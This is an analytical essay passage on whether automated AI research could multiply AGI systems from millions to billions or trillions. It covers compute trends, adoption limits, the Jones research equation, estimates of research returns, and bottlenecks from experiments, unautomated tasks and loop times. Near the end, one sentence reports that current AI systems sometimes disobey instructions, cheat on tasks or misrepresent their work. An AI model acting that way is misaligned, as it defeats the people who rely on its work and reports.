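Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses a similar calculation to argue that AI could transform science without a software feedback loop. It measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much. It estimates that compute for running AI grows 2.5-fold a year and that the cost of running a model of given ability falls tenfold a year. Together these would increase AI research effort 25-fold a year, while the number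 of human researchers grows about 4 percent. Once AI systems were doing as much research as people, total research effort would start to grow far faster than it does now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider what would happen if these trends slowed. In their moderate scenario, power and other constraints eventually stop companies from training larger models, and AI research effort grows about 12-fold a year on average over a decade. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers. Compute for running AI then doubles each year and efficiency improves 2.5-fold, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The essay later gives this as ten-billion-fold, which does not match the growth rate. If all of that fivefold annual growth went into running more systems, ten million systems would become a billion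 in just under three years.

The estimate of 25 times a year is probably too high for population growth. Its efficiency factor of 10 comes mainly from falling prices. The price of matching GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to about $0.04 by early 2025. Some of that fall reflects cheaper hardware, which is already partly counted in the growth in compute, and some may reflect competition. Replacing the 10 with Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 3 gives 7.5 times a year, the same as the fast case above.

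The argument requires far less than 25, though. In Forethought's simple model of research, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600 times. The slow case, in which effort doubles every year, would be enough because it gives a 1,024-fold increase over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse require a 10,000-fold increase instead, because they accept that physical experiments would hold research back. That takes growth of about 2.5 times a year, which is more than the slow case provides but well below the fast case.

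The allowance for experiments is the weakest part of the argument, since it is a guess. A five-year drug trial will not finish sooner because a million more AI systems are analysing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance enough on their own to make up for slower fields, and that abundant researchers would choose their experiments much better. They may be right about the average pace of discovery, but that pace matters less for the number of systems, which in the slow and fast cases grows whether or not AI does any research.

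### Why use could lag behind capacity

Price would hold back demand at first. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes developer Peter Steinberger, whose 100 coding agents cost about $13,000 each per month, or $3,000 each if he optimised how they ran. A billion agents at $3,000 a month would cost $36 trillion a year, almost a third of world output. But if the price fell by a factor of 5 each year, the low end of what Gundlach and colleagues found, then after two years a billion agents would cost about $1.4 trillion a year, which is a very large market but not an impossible one.

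Each extra system is also likely to be worth less than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a scenario in which everyone already has a hundred PhDs checking every tiny decision, so another AI chip might earn less than it costs. The article predicts this will happen if AI systems remain unable to do physical work, because thinking alone can accomplish only so much.

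Unreliable systems need people to watch them, so the number of available supervisors limits how many can be used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene at least once. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tried six models, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, on its own staff's work, and that none met its standard for an employee. If each agent needed 15 minutes of a person's attention in an eight-hour day, one person could supervise 32 agents. A billion agents would then need about 31 million full-time supervisors, roughly the number of software engineers in the world.

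A true AGI would need much less supervision than these models, but it might still spread slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that researchers can invent new methods quickly, but that turning them into useful products takes longer, and that organisations adopt those products only as fast as their people can change how they work. Electricity took decades to raise factory productivity because owners first had to rearrange their buildings, retrain workers and change how they managed production. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further in areas such as medicine, where mistakes can be fatal.

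Many AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after the median date for machines being able to outperform people at every task. Some of this gap probably comes from how the survey worded its questions. Full automation is also a much higher bar than a billion running systems, which could exist while most people still had jobs.

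### Where use could grow quickly

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AGI would be easier to adopt than electricity. Each factory had to be rebuilt separately to use electricity, and each new employee has to learn the job, but once a developer had taught an AGI a job, every copy could do it. 80,000 Hours argues that digital workers could drop into existing jobs and so spread far faster than earlier technologies. This seems right for work that people already do remotely, through documents and messages that an AGI could also use. It is less convincing for jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge or require a person to be legally responsible for the result.

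Another reply is that AI companies can use their own systems first. They know the technology well, they have the chips, and they don't need to persuade a customer. At the start of 2026, the typical researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. The typical researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this spending has recently doubled about every month.

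Doubling every month cannot last, because OpenAI's computing power has been growing only about fourfold a year. AI companies also employ too few people to closely supervise very large numbers of agents. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people do frontier AI research, so even with a thousand agents each, they would supervise fewer than ten million. Supervising a billion systems would take many more users, unless the systems could manage one another.

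Software engineers are the obvious next group. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 30 million engineers worldwide and a 2025 survey in which 47 percent of developers used AI every day. If all 30 million used agents as heavily as OpenAI's research staff did in August 2026, about 93 million agents would be working during an ordinary workday. Reaching a billion would take more than 30 agents per engineer.

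At present, a shortage of chips seems more likely than a shortage of users. The number of tokens that AI providers process has been growing about 10 times a year, according to Epoch AI, while the number that the world's chips could produce with a model of fixed size has been growing 3.4 times a year. Epoch AI also calculates that if all developers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The top of that range is eight times what the GB200 and GB300 chips could supply for very long requests. These comparisons are rough, because some of the growth in tokens may come from small models that need few chips.

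If demand outgrew supply, the price of using large models would rise. Epoch AI expects everyday users would then move to smaller, cheaper models, while companies kept the largest ones for valuable work such as programming. A few industries could therefore employ tens of millions of AGIs even if most of the economy had barely begun to use them. In the fast case, capacity would grow from ten million to a hundred million in about fourteen months. Slow adoption would probably start to matter around then, because employing the next 900 million AGIs would mean finding work for them in hospitals, schools, banks and government offices, where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest.

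## How AI research done by AI could make the number grow faster and faster

If AI systems did all the research that makes AI software more efficient, ten million AGI systems could become a billion in about a year and a half without any new chips. At a constant pace of improvement, the same growth would take nearly four years. The shorter time requires each improvement to help the AI systems find the next one sooner. The history of AI research gives some support for this assumption, but the estimates are so rough that the assumption could easily be false.

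### Once around the loop

A company might run AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. If the researchers find a way to run the same model with half as much compute, the chips can run twice as many researchers. The larger team then looks for the next halving.

Whether the next halving comes sooner depends on how much harder it is to find. If each one takes 60 percent more research than the last, twice as many researchers would find it in 80 percent of the time. If the first halving took ten months, the second would take eight, the third about six and a half, and the tenth about six weeks. But if each halving took two and a half times as much research as the last, the doubled team would need 25 percent longer each time, so progress would slow down even though every generation of AI was improving the next.

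Older technologies have had similar loops. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. But as with Engelbart's tools, people still did the thinking, so the number of designers didn't double whenever the number of chips did.

### The standard model

Most recent calculations start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

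d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

- *A* is the efficiency of AI software, which starts at 1. When a system of the same ability needs half as much compute, *A* is 2.
- d*A*/d*t* is how fast *A* is rising at a given moment.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- λ shows how much effort researchers duplicate. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many, because they repeat one another's work or have trouble coordinating.
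- β shows how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, which is δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β). As long as people do the research, *L* doesn't depend on *A*. If their number stays constant, growth slows as *A* rises, so a company has to keep hiring to maintain its pace.

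Full automation changes this because the researchers are now copies of the software. Their number depends on how much compute is available to run them, *C*, and on how efficiently they run:

*L* = *C* × *A*

Substituting this into the first equation gives:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

The percentage growth rate is now δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β). With a fixed stock of chips, only *A* changes. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as *A* rises. If they are equal, *A* doubles at a constant rate, and if λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

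The returns to research effort, *r*, equal λ ÷ β, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. If research effort doubles at a steady rate, efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of effort. In the example where each halving of compute takes 60 percent more research, λ is 1 and β is about two thirds, so *r* is about 1.5.

Ord instead uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both versions have the same threshold of 1, but their values usually differ elsewhere. For example, if λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, λ ÷ β is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

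When λ is larger than β, *A* reaches infinity on a particular date in the equation. Ord describes a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that shows why. Suppose computing speed first doubles in two years. AI researchers who run twice as fast then double it again in one year, the next doubling takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. But he thinks this faster kind of growth could describe the early part of a process that later levels off, as exponential growth often does well.

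The human population long followed a similar equation. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. The pattern broke down in the twentieth century, when birth rates fell, long before the population could reach the infinite size the equation predicts.

Growth can also speed up without limit while *A* stays finite at every date. In Ord's example, each researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from one another's work. He thinks this exact form is a narrow possibility, but that delays in the loop make growth of this general kind much more likely.

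Ord says that this model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because *A* measures efficiency. He considers that a limitation, since AI systems could also do research to become more intelligent. The focus on efficiency is convenient for counting AGI systems, because the model's main output is how many copies a given stock of chips can run.

### Estimating *r* from past research

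Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled six times while effort doubled five times, *r* is 1.2.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made this comparison for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and efficiency by existing estimates of how quickly the field's software had improved. They then started from a broad range of possible values for *r* and used Bayesian statistics to calculate which values best fit the data.

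Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues give a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, which is entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data there are compatible with either acceleration or a slowdown.

Counting papers misses research from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which today's language models use but which came largely from computer vision. The efficiency data are also thin, because each field has only an average rate of improvement rather than yearly measurements. Ho and Whitfill therefore had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although the arrival of models that reason at length may have sped it up.

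Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort at a single company. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, partly because OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. With that weighting, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, while the efficiency of training language models grew about threefold. This gives an *r* of about 0.96.

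*r* for language models is 1.9 with one measure of research effort and 0.96 with the other. The second figure may be too low because it leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also benefits from. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise *r*. But the second figure also counts growth in compute as well as labour, so the returns from adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips could be much lower than 0.96.

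Chan and colleagues give another reason to think that all these estimates are too high. Researchers' compute grew rapidly throughout the period, and some of their ideas worked only because of it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. An estimate that credits all of these gains to research will overstate what researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools and further training for particular tasks, and including them would raise *r*.

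Perhaps the biggest problem with using existing estimates to predict the number of AGI systems is that they measure how efficiently developers *train* models, while the number of copies depends on how efficiently chips *run* them. If researchers halved the compute needed to train a model without reducing the compute needed to run it, the same chips would run no more copies. The developer could train a more capable model instead, and Chan and colleagues' calculation then assumes that the gain in ability equals the benefit of a proportional increase in the number of researchers. They say it is unknown whether *r* is similar for training and running efficiency.

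### How fast software has improved

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes the case that fixed hardware need not prevent an explosion. It concludes that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has been growing, which would put *r* above 1. Eth and Davidson gathered estimates of how long software takes to become twice as efficient:

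| Task | Type of efficiency | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2017 | Running | 15 months |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Training | 16 months |
| Translation | Training | 4 to 6 months |
| Playing Go | Training | 4 months |
| Playing the video game Dota | Training | 25 days |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | Training | 8 months |
| Language models since late 2021 | Price of running | 3.6 months |

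They give the most weight to language models, partly because AI that can automate research will most likely be based on them. The estimate of 8 months has a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months, and they consider it too slow because it leaves out improvements made after training. They consider 3.6 months too fast because it is based on prices, which also fall for reasons other than better software. They settle on about six months for both training and running.

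That is a reasonable compromise, but it relies on prices to estimate running efficiency, the half that matters most to the number of copies. Only the image recognition row measures running efficiency directly, and its rate is one of the slowest in the table.

Eth and Davidson also looked at algorithms outside AI. For problems with very large datasets, close to half of the families of algorithms barely became more efficient over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. If AGI needs a very different kind of software from today's language models, its efficiency might therefore improve much more slowly than theirs has.

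Eth and Davidson also expect progress to speed up immediately, whatever *r* is, because a company could run so many AI researchers. The value of *r* then determines whether the faster pace keeps accelerating or fades. They conclude that the first systems able to do all AI research might create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even on the same chips.

### A pace ten times faster

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how long AI progress would take to become ten times as fast as it is today. They average the central estimates for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39.

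Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. Reaching ten times the original growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double training efficiency. Nine doublings, each taking 76 percent as long as the last, would take about 17 months in total. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

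The calculation slightly overestimates the time needed, because it assumes that growth does not speed up within each doubling. If growth speeds up continuously, the same numbers give about 15 months.

Nine doublings are a 512-fold increase. If all of that increase went into running more copies, ten million AGI systems would become about five billion by the time progress was ten times as fast. The number would be enormous before progress reached the extreme pace that people usually associate with an intelligence explosion.

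### From ten million to a trillion on the same chips

Suppose, for example, that the number of chips is fixed, with enough at the start to run ten million AGI systems, and that β is 1 and *r* is 1.5, which makes λ 1.5 as well. Software efficiency initially grows at a rate of 3.3-fold a year, which means doubling about every seven months. That doubling time is between Eth and Davidson's compromise of six months and the estimate of eight months for training language models. All the gains go into running more copies of equal ability, and a constant share of the copies does AI research.

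The time it takes for the number of systems to grow by a factor of *A* is then:

*t* = 1.675 × (1 − 1/√*A*) years

For a hundredfold increase, √*A* is 10, so the time is 1.675 × 0.9, or about 1.5 years.

| Number of systems | With the feedback loop | At a constant 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 13.7 months | 1.9 years |
| 1 billion | 18.1 months | 3.9 years |
| 10 billion | 19.5 months | 5.8 years |
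| 100 billion | 19.9 months | 7.7 years |
| 1 trillion | 20.0 months | 9.6 years |

The accelerating population wouldn't look very unusual for most of the first year. Its first doubling would take about six months instead of seven. The first tenfold increase would take more than a year, the second a little over four months, and the last about four days. A trillion systems would arrive two months after the first billion if nothing intervened.

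In the earlier fast case, where efficiency tripled and the supply of chips grew 2.5-fold each year, it took 2.3 years to reach a billion systems. With the feedback loop, the number reaches a billion sooner, even without new chips. Companies would presumably keep buying chips, and if the supply still grew 2.5-fold a year, the number would reach a billion in under ten months in this model.

### What the result depends on

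The result is very sensitive to *r*. These times keep β at 1 and the starting pace at 3.3-fold a year:

| *r* | Ten million to a billion | Ten million to a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.3 years | 85 years |
| 1 | 3.9 years | 9.6 years |
| 1.2 | 2.5 years | 3.8 years |
| 1.5 | 1.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 1.9 | 11 months | 11 months and 5 days |

Every value in the table is consistent with the evidence. With an *r* of 1.2, the lowest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the loop shortens the time to reach a billion systems by a little over a year and the time to reach a trillion by almost six years. With an *r* of 0.7, software improvements alone would take so long that growth in the number of systems would depend mostly on new chips.

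The speed depends on λ − β, so it can't be calculated from *r* alone. In the example, λ is 1.5, which means that doubling the number of researchers would nearly triple the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call values of λ above 1 unrealistic, although their method produces them. They hope the ratio *r* is more reliable than λ and β are separately. If λ is 1 and β is two thirds, *r* is still 1.5, but the number of systems reaches a billion in two years instead of one and a half, and a trillion almost six months later. This version seems more plausible, and it is still much faster than growth without the loop.

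The starting pace matters just as much. If efficiency at first doubled every 15 months, as it did for running image recognition, each step in the example would take a little more than twice as long, and reaching a billion systems would take over three years. If instead automating research made progress five times as fast from the first day, each step would take a fifth as long as in the example, and reaching a billion would take less than four months.

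We can't use the model to estimate how large that initial jump would be. With a λ of 1.5, it implies that replacing a few thousand human researchers with a thousand times as many AI researchers would make progress more than 30,000 times as fast overnight. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, since they would have to wait for experiments to finish. Jones's equation was meant for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. The example avoids the absurd jump by assuming that AI researchers begin at the pace people have already achieved, which is probably too slow if there are millions of them.

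It also assumes that every improvement reaches every chip immediately and that researchers never run short of compute for experiments. Those assumptions are least believable near the end, when the modelled population grows tenfold in four days, even though a frontier training run can now take three months or more. Dividing up the work is another difficulty. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell arguing that progress may be limited by how well people or machines can coordinate millions of virtual researchers and recombine their results.

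### How far software could improve

Software can't become infinitely efficient, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. The size of the burst depends on how much improvement is possible before that happens. In the example, a hundredfold gain is enough for a billion systems, but a trillion requires a 100,000-fold gain.

Converting these numbers into model sizes makes them easier to judge. An AGI that uses 10¹³ FLOP per second and works at ten tokens a second has about 500 billion active parameters. If all the gains came from shrinking the model, a billion systems running on the same chips would have about five billion parameters each. Models of that size already run on ordinary laptops, but none of them is an AGI. A trillion systems would have about five million parameters each, around 1/300 as many as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Ho and Whitfill say that even infinitely many copies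 of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world.

Some of the gain could instead come from using fewer tokens for each task. But even if an AGI used a hundredth of the tokens, it would need to fit into about 500 million parameters for the chips to run a trillion workers. A model that small seems very unlikely to be able to do nearly all cognitive work as well as a skilled human, though a hundredfold gain in total efficiency seems quite possible.

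Davidson tried to estimate the limits in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. He interviewed people about how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, asked others to review those guesses, and ran a simulation that drew values at random from the resulting ranges. He describes these estimates as especially speculative. In a later comment, he accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than his simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range should also make small explosions more likely, unless it extends only upwards.

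The limits matter much less for reaching a billion systems than for reaching a trillion. If software could become only a thousand times more efficient, the loop could still produce a billion systems within a couple of years, as long as *r* stayed well above 1 for the first seven doublings. But with that limit, the same chips could never run more than ten billion systems. Reaching a trillion would take at least a hundred times as much computing power, which chip factories and power stations would have to supply.

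## What could slow the feedback loop, and what has been measured so far

AI is already speeding up AI research, but nobody has shown that the speed-up can sustain itself. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, mostly because AI helps with the research. The example in which ten million AGI systems become a billion in a year and a half depends on that help continuing to grow, and several things could stop that growth. The AI systems doing the research could run short of chips for experiments, or have to wait for people to do the tasks they can't. They could also lack the data to learn some skills. And each round of improvement takes time, however many researchers there are.

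### Chips for experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to test it by training a model. If a company ran a hundred times as many AI researchers with no more chips for experiments, each researcher could run only a hundredth as many tests. The shortage of chips would hardly matter if careful thought could replace most experiments, but otherwise the extra researchers would spend their time waiting to run tests.

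In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily compute and labour can replace each other at AI companies. They gathered estimates of staff, wages, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. From these, they estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company's compute per employee rises when compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages. Compute and labour can largely replace each other if σ is above 1, but a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve if σ is below 1.

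Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. That gives a σ of 2.58, so plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce compute. Progress would then accelerate whenever *r* is above 1, as in the standard model.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a model that counts experiments instead of compute. It assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs of its time, or at least a fixed fraction of their size. Because those runs grew quickly, the cost of one experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. This is expected if researchers can't do without experiments. They estimate σ at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments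 achieves nothing, and progress could accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

The two models differ on whether experiments must grow with frontier training runs. Suppose a company can spend 10²⁶ FLOP on experiments and its largest training run takes 10²⁵. It can run ten full-sized experiments, but only one if the next frontier run is ten times larger. If experiments a thousandth of the size predicted the results of full-sized ones, it could run 10,000 at first and 1,000 later. That is a thousand times more experiments in each case, but the number still falls tenfold as the frontier run grows. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that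 researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. A different ratio would not change Whitfill and Wu's results if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether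 it did. Their first estimate is also fragile. When they calculate the price of compute differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, although they describe the results of all their checks as similar.

A shortage of chips for experiments would probably limit growth in the ability of AGI systems more than growth in their number. Companies may have to test ideas at a larger scale to make a model more capable. But they can test ways to run the same model more cheaply, and so run more copies of it, on smaller and smaller versions, which lets the same chips run more and more experiments.

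This argument is weaker if most improvements work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training methods recently became 2.5 times more efficient each year for frontier models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If training runs stopped growing, progress might slow. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less worrying explanation for the difference, that researchers concentrated on methods for large models because they expected to keep getting more compute.

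### Tasks that AI can't do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do the tasks that used to fill 90 of them. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project can go at most ten times as fast, even if the AI finishes its part instantly. The weakest-link argument is that the slowest necessary task limits the speed of the whole project in this way.

The table shows how much faster the whole project becomes.

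| Share of the work that AI does | AI is 10 times as fast as people | 100 times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 99.9 percent | 9.9 times | 91 times | 1,000 times |

The project needs both faster AI and a larger share to keep speeding up, because faster AI barely helps in the top row and a larger share barely helps in the left-hand column.

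Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this idea into a model of AI research. He objects that in the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. That model implies that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress. Improving capability alone forces a company to spread the same compute over more and more tasks.

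An explosion is possible in this model even though AI never automates everything, as long as the share of tasks that need people shrinks quickly enough. The limit is also looser than in the 100-day example, because Tadepalli assumes that extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for scarce human work. With 90 percent of tasks automated and unlimited compute, his formula gives a maximum of about 370 times the research effort of the people alone, instead of ten times.

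Capability and efficiency each have their own version of *r*, and both must be above 1 for an explosion to happen. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), so either could be below 1. The capability estimate is based partly on METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate has doubled every four to seven months. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion happens 49 percent of the time, and efficiency has the lower *r* 80 percent of the time.

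If Tadepalli is right, slow gains in efficiency are a more serious obstacle than hard-to-automate tasks. Slow gains would also limit how many copies the chips could run. An explosion never happens in the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it happens in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. His model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so adding a possible shortage of chips for experiments would lower the probability of an explosion below 49 percent. His capability estimate also relies on software and research tasks with measured completion times, and those may be easier to automate than choosing which problems deserve a year of work.

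### Data that is slow to collect

AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result. In programming, for example, a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass their tests. Automatic checking matters more as other training data runs short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to demonstrate skills beyond their own.

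Mathematics, programming and much of AI research allow this kind of quick checking. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether it got faster. In biology, testing a drug proposed by a model may require results from cells, animals or patients, which take longer to arrive, cost more and are harder to interpret. Ord adds that even unlimited compute might not be enough in fields where nobody has a clear way of scoring the answers.

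An explosion could therefore be narrow. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, the abilities that help with AI research improve faster and faster while the abilities that matter to most of the economy do not. The world's chips might then mostly run systems that are excellent at programming and mathematics but fail at ordinary office work, and few of these systems would count as AGIs. Cunningham and colleagues think they could still help produce broader systems, for example by discovering a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples.

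It is easy to check whether a change makes a model cheaper to run, so AI may be especially good at finding such changes. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI research to help more with this than with new model designs, which are expensive to test. But some of these gains are tightly limited. If the code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double the number of copies the chip runs. Similarly, if AI improves only one of two processes that each account for half of the cost, the total cost can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls until AI can also improve the other parts.

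### The time each loop takes

AI researchers can't use a better model until someone has designed, trained and tested it. The standard equation leaves out this delay, treating research as a continuous flow in which each small gain immediately helps to produce the next. Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the generation time. He argues that it largely determines whether growth could become infinite on a particular date, as the standard equation predicts when *r* is above 1.

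Suppose each loop takes three months and increases efficiency by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, efficiency rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806, and about 3.3 million after five loops. It eventually grows faster than any exponential, because each loop multiplies efficiency by more than the last. But it stays finite at every date, because only a finite number of loops have finished by then and each has added a finite amount. If efficiency instead grew continuously, at a rate equal to its square, it would reach infinity in a finite time.

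Growth can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many loops fit in before it, so the loops must shrink quickly enough for their lengths to have a finite sum. Solomonoff's doublings meet this condition, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years never adds up to more than four years. Loops of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … years also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their sum eventually exceeds any limit.

Under Ord's singularity theorem, growth becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the loop times have a finite sum and the improvements add up without limit. Even very large improvements can't make up for loop times that shrink too slowly, but a small, constant improvement per loop is enough if the times shrink fast enough.

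Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero in practice. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, while developing a better way to train models takes months. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but these improvements would soon run out unless the model itself changed.

Suppose the number of AGI systems grows as in Solomonoff's example, but no doubling can take less than three months. Growing from ten million systems to a billion would then take about 4.4 years, a few months longer than without the minimum. Reaching a trillion would take about 6.9 years instead of just under four. A minimum loop time therefore delays later growth much more than early growth.

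Ord suggests that under such a limit, growth in a real explosion might accelerate while AI sped up the feedback loop from human to machine speed. Growth would then continue at a fast but steady rate, and eventually level off as the possible improvements ran out.

The number of systems could still rise suddenly, in large, visible steps. In the squaring example, ten million systems would become 18 billion after the fourth loop and 33 trillion after the fifth, three months later. An 1,800-fold gain from one round of research seems very unlikely, but the example shows that growth can be sudden even with long pauses between improvements.

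Companies may also find ways to avoid the longest delays. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can improve a model repeatedly after its main training run, and more efficient training would shorten the run needed to reach a given ability. The researchers don't know how far either approach can go. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times. He warns that measuring the returns to research over a limited period can't establish whether an explosion is under way, since those returns may rise or fall later.

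### How much of the research AI does

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that Anthropic's models lead 26 percent of its AI research and development, by the company's own measure. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August, and describe it as work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic also reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025.

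AI is also getting better at deciding what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

OpenAI has similarly reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents inside the company grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 (Cunningham and colleagues). But people still have to step in. Chan and colleagues note that today's AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and can't complete some tasks at all.

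AI's rising share of the work does not show how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 74 percent at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come mainly from AI helping people with their own part of the work.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

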